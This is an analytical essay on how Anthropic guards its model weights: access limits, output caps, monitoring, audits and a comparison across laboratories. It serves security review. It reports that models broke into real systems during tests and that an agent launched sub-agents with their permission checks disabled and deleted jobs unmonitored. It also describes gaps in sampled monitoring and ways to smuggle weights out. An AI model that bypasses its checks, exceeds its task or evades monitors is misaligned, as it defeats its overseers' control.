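Under the standard, Anthropic promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could presumably assemble such teams, and have a motive because they also compete with Anthropic. With a senior executive's backing, a team could reach the machines that run Claude and alter the access logs, or divert network traffic to a machine it controlled. Someone with unlimited physical access to a running machine can probably read the weights from its memory. The critic concluded that Anthropic was not highly protected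 against attackers it had promised to stop.

The critic complained that Anthropic had promised more than it could deliver, and that this made its other promises harder to rely on. The critic did not call Anthropic's choice of data centres reckless. The critic also thought a theft was unlikely, and put the chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year at about 6 per cent.

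In the company's defense, one Anthropic employee replied that ASL-3 protections applied in every cloud environment, with no exceptions for any partner. This matches the May 2025 report, in which Anthropic requires partners to have equivalent controls, including protection against insiders, audit logs and approval of access. Staff also replied that the threat was out of scope, because the May 2025 footnote excluded sophisticated insiders and cloud companies' staff could count as insiders.

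It's hard to hold both positions about the same people, because Anthropic only needs to show that it could stop cloud staff if the standard covers them, and in that case the footnote is no defence. Another employee later made a clearer distinction, under which only people with authorised access to the weights are sophisticated insiders. The standard would then still cover cloud staff who can reach the machines but have no such access, and the employee had the impression that Anthropic was highly protected against them. The employee added that someone else had made the decision and that they didn't know all the details.

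Another defence concerned Amazon's Nitro system, server hardware designed so that no Amazon employee can log in and read a customer's data. A security firm had reviewed the design and found no gaps, and this was the only outside inspection anyone cited in the argument. The review is good evidence that the design would stop a lone technician from misusing an account, but weaker evidence that it would stop a team with time, tools and an executive's permission to open the machines. The critic pointed to a long history of successful attacks by people with physical access to the hardware.

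The critic has the better argument about the wording. A reader who sees corporate espionage teams on the list of attackers would not expect a footnote about insiders to exclude the three companies best placed to attempt such espionage. But the critic didn't demonstrate an attack on these machines, and Anthropic didn't publish evidence that one would fail, so the alleged breach remains unproven.

A narrow interface for Anthropic's researchers would not have been enough, because someone who reads a machine's memory directly bypasses the interface. Confidential computing is the more relevant defence against this.

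The dispute also led to rough public guesses about how many people have access, though nobody gave an actual count. The critic had taken "sophisticated insiders" to mean 50 to 100 people, and thought the broader definition covered 2,000 to 3,000. An Anthropic employee doubted that thousands of people at the company's partners had authorised access, and thought the definition covered fewer outsiders, if any, than Anthropic staff.

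### Ten controls, and whom they stop

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic named ten notable controls that protect weights, and no longer called the output limits preliminary. It confirmed that its protections still did not cover sophisticated insiders, although its new policy omitted the footnote about them. Anthropic said that stopping them would take more security investment than it had yet made.

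The table shows how each control would affect two people who want to copy the weights, a researcher with approved access and an intruder trying to use her account. The effects are inferences from Anthropic's short descriptions.

| Control | Effect on the researcher | Effect on the intruder |
|---|---|---|
| Output-rate limits | Slow her down by an unpublished amount | The same |
| Approval by a second employee | She must persuade a colleague once per request | Must deceive or compromise a second person |
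| Only approved software on employees' devices | Little | Blocks much malware on her laptop |
| Hardware security keys | None, because she has one | A stolen password isn't enough |
| Only approved devices can connect | None | Must work through her own device |
| Blocks on saving weights outside approved cloud storage | Close the most direct route out | The same |
| Hourly login for privileged cloud accounts | A slight nuisance | A stolen session soon expires |
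| Separation between parts of the network | Little, if her work is in the right part | Harder to reach the weights from elsewhere |
| Central monitoring with automatic alarms | May catch her | May catch the intruder |
| Rejection of requests from unapproved networks | None | Stolen credentials fail on the intruder's own machines |

All ten measures would hinder the intruder, but six would do little or nothing to stop the researcher, as one would expect from a security programme that leaves people like her out of scope. To constrain her, the company relies on her colleague's judgement, the storage block, the alarms and the output limits.

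The hourly login depends on another control, a low output limit. Without one, an intruder with a stolen session could copy the whole model before the login expired, though the login might prevent a second theft. A connection of 1 gigabit per second can carry 450 GB in an hour, and the 4-bit version of the example model is only 250 GB. To keep the hour's loss to 1 GB, the company would have to cap output at about 280 KB per second.

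Anthropic published its next Risk Report in August 2026. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of the document, the appendix on weights lists ten controls, which match those in the February report. Anthropic withheld caveats on six of the controls without saying which. In February, the only control with a visible redaction was approval by a second employee, which determines who gets raw access.

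Withholding the caveats is reasonable, since they would help a thief find weak points. But at most four of the ten descriptions hold without caveats, and outsiders can't tell which. For example, the output limit may or may not have an exception for large research jobs.

According to the blogger, Anthropic also wrote that no frontier developer, including Anthropic, could yet stop sophisticated insiders or the most advanced state attackers. Its admission about itself is credible, but its claim about competitors is weaker because Anthropic doesn't inspect their systems.

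It gave three reasons why protecting weights would become harder. New computing sites vary in security, attackers' abilities are improving faster than defences, and the incentive to steal is growing. As the company makes its models harder to imitate or to use without safeguards, stealing the weights looks more attractive. A company would add to this incentive if it gave customers a narrow interface but left its researchers with raw access.

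### The pilot that Anthropic didn't choose

The clearest evidence about access to raw weights comes from a list of research projects that Anthropic considered. In February 2026 the company set a goal of starting one to three ambitious security projects by April. *Previous goals* (2026), Anthropic's archive of its old targets, lists the candidates. One was to test a system in which all interaction with its models, including internal research and training, "uses APIs rather than interaction with raw model weights".

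That is a narrow interface for everyone, and it is very close to what RAND had proposed less than two years earlier. A company would be unlikely to list it as an ambitious experiment if its staff already worked that way. So in February 2026 at least some of Anthropic's research or training still involved raw weights. We can't tell from the wording whether most researchers already used APIs and only a few specialised jobs needed raw access, or whether raw access was routine.

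By April 2 Anthropic had chosen two projects other than the API pilot. One was a small prototype of its main workflows under extreme security, including isolated networks with limited remote connections. The other was a way to prove that a model's output came from a particular set of weights, so the company could tell if an attacker had altered the model.

The prototype overlaps with the API pilot, because researchers on an isolated network also need an approved way to use the model. In May, Anthropic (2026) postponed the prototype's first phase from May 15 to September 30 to put the staff on more immediate security work. Early discussions had also made the company sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. The delay may have been a good choice if the immediate work closed larger gaps.

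On October 19 Anthropic reported that it had built prototype environments and was running real workloads in them to measure how much they reduce productivity. This measurement would be valuable because the argument over narrow interfaces has so far relied on complaints and guesses, but Anthropic hasn't published any results. It gave little attention to the physical security that the original plan included.

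It also said that it planned to deploy inference systems in isolated environments "in the near future", and had begun to put some of the necessary controls into production. Inference is the easier part to isolate, as RAND's design for highly secure data centres also suggests. An isolated inference system would protect the copies that serve customers, but it wouldn't restrict a researcher who opens a checkpoint elsewhere.

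The other project produced a working prototype on Anthropic's production systems, and the company now signs all its internal token traffic. Signing could help against an intruder who hides weights in the wording of a model's answers, because altered answers might fail the signature check. But Anthropic says the system is meant to detect tampering, and it hasn't claimed that the system limits theft.

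Anthropic separately aims to make a strong majority of a long list of security improvements by July 1, 2027. The public version of its goals is partly redacted, but all full-time employees can read the full version. An employee who noticed that the company was missing a target on weight access would therefore be well placed to report it.

### What changed after the incidents of 2026

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests, and in August the UK AI Security Institute reported a similar incident with Claude Mythos 5. Most of the changes in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, concern the closed environments where models are tested. They include a program that blocks attempts to escape, stronger isolation for risky tests, and rules for outside testers. These changes do not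 limit which employees can read the weights.

The same post does describe two changes that concern weights. Anthropic reduced the number of "human and automated accounts with standing access" to systems that hold weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. Both came from a company-wide security effort that began in April. Anthropic says most of this work took place before the July incidents, so it would be wrong to call the changes a response to them.

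Anthropic reports that fewer accounts have standing access, which is the closest it comes to reporting that it followed RAND's recommendation to reduce the number of people with access. The reduction also covers automated accounts, which is useful, but Anthropic does not give the number of accounts before or after. It also groups systems that hold weights with systems that hold customer data, so most of the reduction could have been in access to customer data.

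Standing access is permission that doesn't expire. A company could eliminate it and still let 300 people request temporary access at any time. That would improve security, since an intruder who took over one of those accounts when no temporary access was active wouldn't already have permission to reach the weights. But the number of people who could get the weights on an ordinary working day might not have changed.

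Blocking outgoing traffic by default controls where data may go, while an output limit controls how much may leave. The block makes the limit easier to apply, because a cluster that can reach only a few approved destinations has fewer connections to measure. But it can't replace the limit, because someone could still send a model to one approved destination over a fast connection.

For the April effort, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, paused most new product features, and set conditions that each team had to meet before returning to its earlier work. Most teams had met them by early summer. This is good evidence that Anthropic took security seriously, but it doesn't show which part of the work dealt with access to model weights.

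### Agents on sensitive machines

One incident in the August Risk Report shows why a list of controls isn't enough. According to rud.is, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off. Automated monitoring covered neither the employee's AI use nor the new agents. One agent deleted a large number of jobs, and people found out when they noticed the jobs were missing.

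Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this. Nothing in the account suggests the agent touched any weights, but a less disruptive action, such as copying a file, might have gone unnoticed. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping their permission checks.

Monitoring by sampling has a similar weakness. For some kinds of internal traffic, Anthropic's monitor examined only 0.2 per cent of the model's exchanges. If each exchange had the same independent chance of selection, a theft that took a single exchange would have a 1 in 500 chance of being sampled. The chance that at least one exchange was sampled would rise to 18 per cent for a theft spread over 100 exchanges and 86 per cent for one spread over 1,000, but the monitor could still fail to identify a sampled exchange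 as part of a theft.

This is another reason for output limits, which can force a thief to take many small steps instead of one large one. Network alarms might catch a large transfer regardless of the sampling rate. Anthropic wrote at the end of August that it had extended its monitoring to most other internal use of agents, but it didn't publish new sampling rates.

In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the office of US Representative Casar listed questions the company had not fully answered, including which of its internal systems a compromised model could reach. A full answer would have to cover the systems that hold model weights.

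In April 2026, a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. For about two weeks, they could use several models, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. Anthropic ended their access within 90 minutes of finding out and reported that they had taken no weights.

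The contractors had reached the models only through an interface, so they lost access when Anthropic withdrew the key. This is an example of the advantage narrow interfaces are meant to provide, but it is limited evidence about Anthropic's researchers, whose access is different.

### What outsiders have inspected

Outsiders have examined parts of Anthropic's security. By May 2025 the company held several standard certifications, some of which required audits, and Anthropic said that outside auditors had suggested important improvements to its first design for ASL-3. It also hired testers to simulate attacks. It did not publish the auditors' findings or the test results, so we don't know whether anyone managed to copy a model.

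General security certifications can't show whether a laboratory restricts weight access to narrow interfaces, because they cover matters such as whether a company manages its risks and follows its own procedures. A company could pass with 300 employees having raw access to the weights, provided it had recorded and approved each person's access.

METR has had much closer access to other parts of Anthropic's work. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* is based partly on a draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version of its February 2026 Risk Report. According to rud.is, a METR employee also spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking Anthropic's monitoring of its agents and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed.

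The two exercises show that Anthropic can let outsiders read redacted text and attack a sensitive system without publishing the details, though neither tested weight security. Anthropic could let outsiders examine the caveats on its ten weight controls in the same way. Since April 2026, it has also allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, to request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewer. The trust could use this power to request a review of the weight controls.

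### Adoption by laboratory

The table below sorts the evidence by the four practices that matter most for raw access. The Amazon entries come from METR's December 2025 comparison of company policies, in which Amazon described its current practice. A company marked "Not checked" may or may not have the control. The table leaves out outside ratings such as the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index.

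| Laboratory | Fewer people | Fewer copies | Narrow interface | Output-rate limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Partly: temporary access with a second person's approval (own account, May 2025); fewer accounts with standing access (own account, August 2026) | Unclear: blocks on storing weights outside approved locations, but no number of copies (own account, February 2026) | Not for all work: a pilot of API-only access was still just a candidate project (own account, February 2026) | Yes, but no figure: "preliminary" at first (own account, May 2025), later without that word (own account, February 2026) |
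| Amazon | Partly: permission groups and hardware tokens (own account, December 2025) | Unclear: allows encrypted local copies (own account, December 2025) | Not checked | Not checked |
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, xAI | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

Every entry that contains evidence relies on the company's own account, and no outside inspection supports any of them. Chinese laboratories are absent because most of the leading Chinese models that outsiders know about have published weights, so raw access to them is already public, as multipliercg observes in *Securing AI from exfiltration*.

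Anthropic doesn't give the number of people with raw weight access in any of the documents discussed above. Whether the other companies in the table publish one has not been checked. Publishing the total probably wouldn't help an attacker much, unlike publishing names, which would show whom to bribe or deceive. But the difference between 40 people and 400 would matter a great deal to anyone repeating Nevo's calculation about untrustworthy employees.

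### What an auditor would need

An auditor should start with a list of every identity that can read the weights, including people, programs, AI agents and cloud staff. The list should distinguish permanent permission from the ability to request it, and show how many identities used their access in the past three months. It also has to include those who could give themselves access, such as administrators, people with emergency permissions and engineers who can change an interface's code. Otherwise, a company could report 20 identities with access and omit 200 people who could obtain it.

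For each interface, the auditor needs to know who can use it, what it returns and who reviewed it. She should also try combinations of functions. Her list of interfaces should include debugging tools and old research servers, even if nobody in the company thinks of them as interfaces.

Figures for outgoing data should cover every connection out of the systems that hold weights, totaled over at least a year. An auditor would compare that total with the size of the smallest copy of the model that could be useful to a thief. She also has to find out where the company counts the data and who can change the counter or grant an exception, because a limit of 1 GB per month gives little protection if a team can have it lifted for a week by messaging a colleague.

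The approvals for full copies are useful only when compared with an independent search of the company's storage. An approved copy should appear in both, and any copy the search finds without an approval was made outside the process. Checking a small sample isn't enough. If a company had 200 checkpoints, five of them unapproved, an auditor who picked 20 at random would miss all five about 59 per cent of the time.

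Finally, the auditor needs the results of attempts to steal a model, including those that succeeded. Testers should try as an approved researcher, as an intruder using that researcher's account and as an AI agent with the same permissions. Anthropic leaves approved researchers outside the scope of its protections, which is a good reason to insist on testing that case there. The results should record how much data each tester got out and how long the company took to notice. Testers could run the whole test without risking real weights by using a file of random numbers as large as the model and stored under the same controls.
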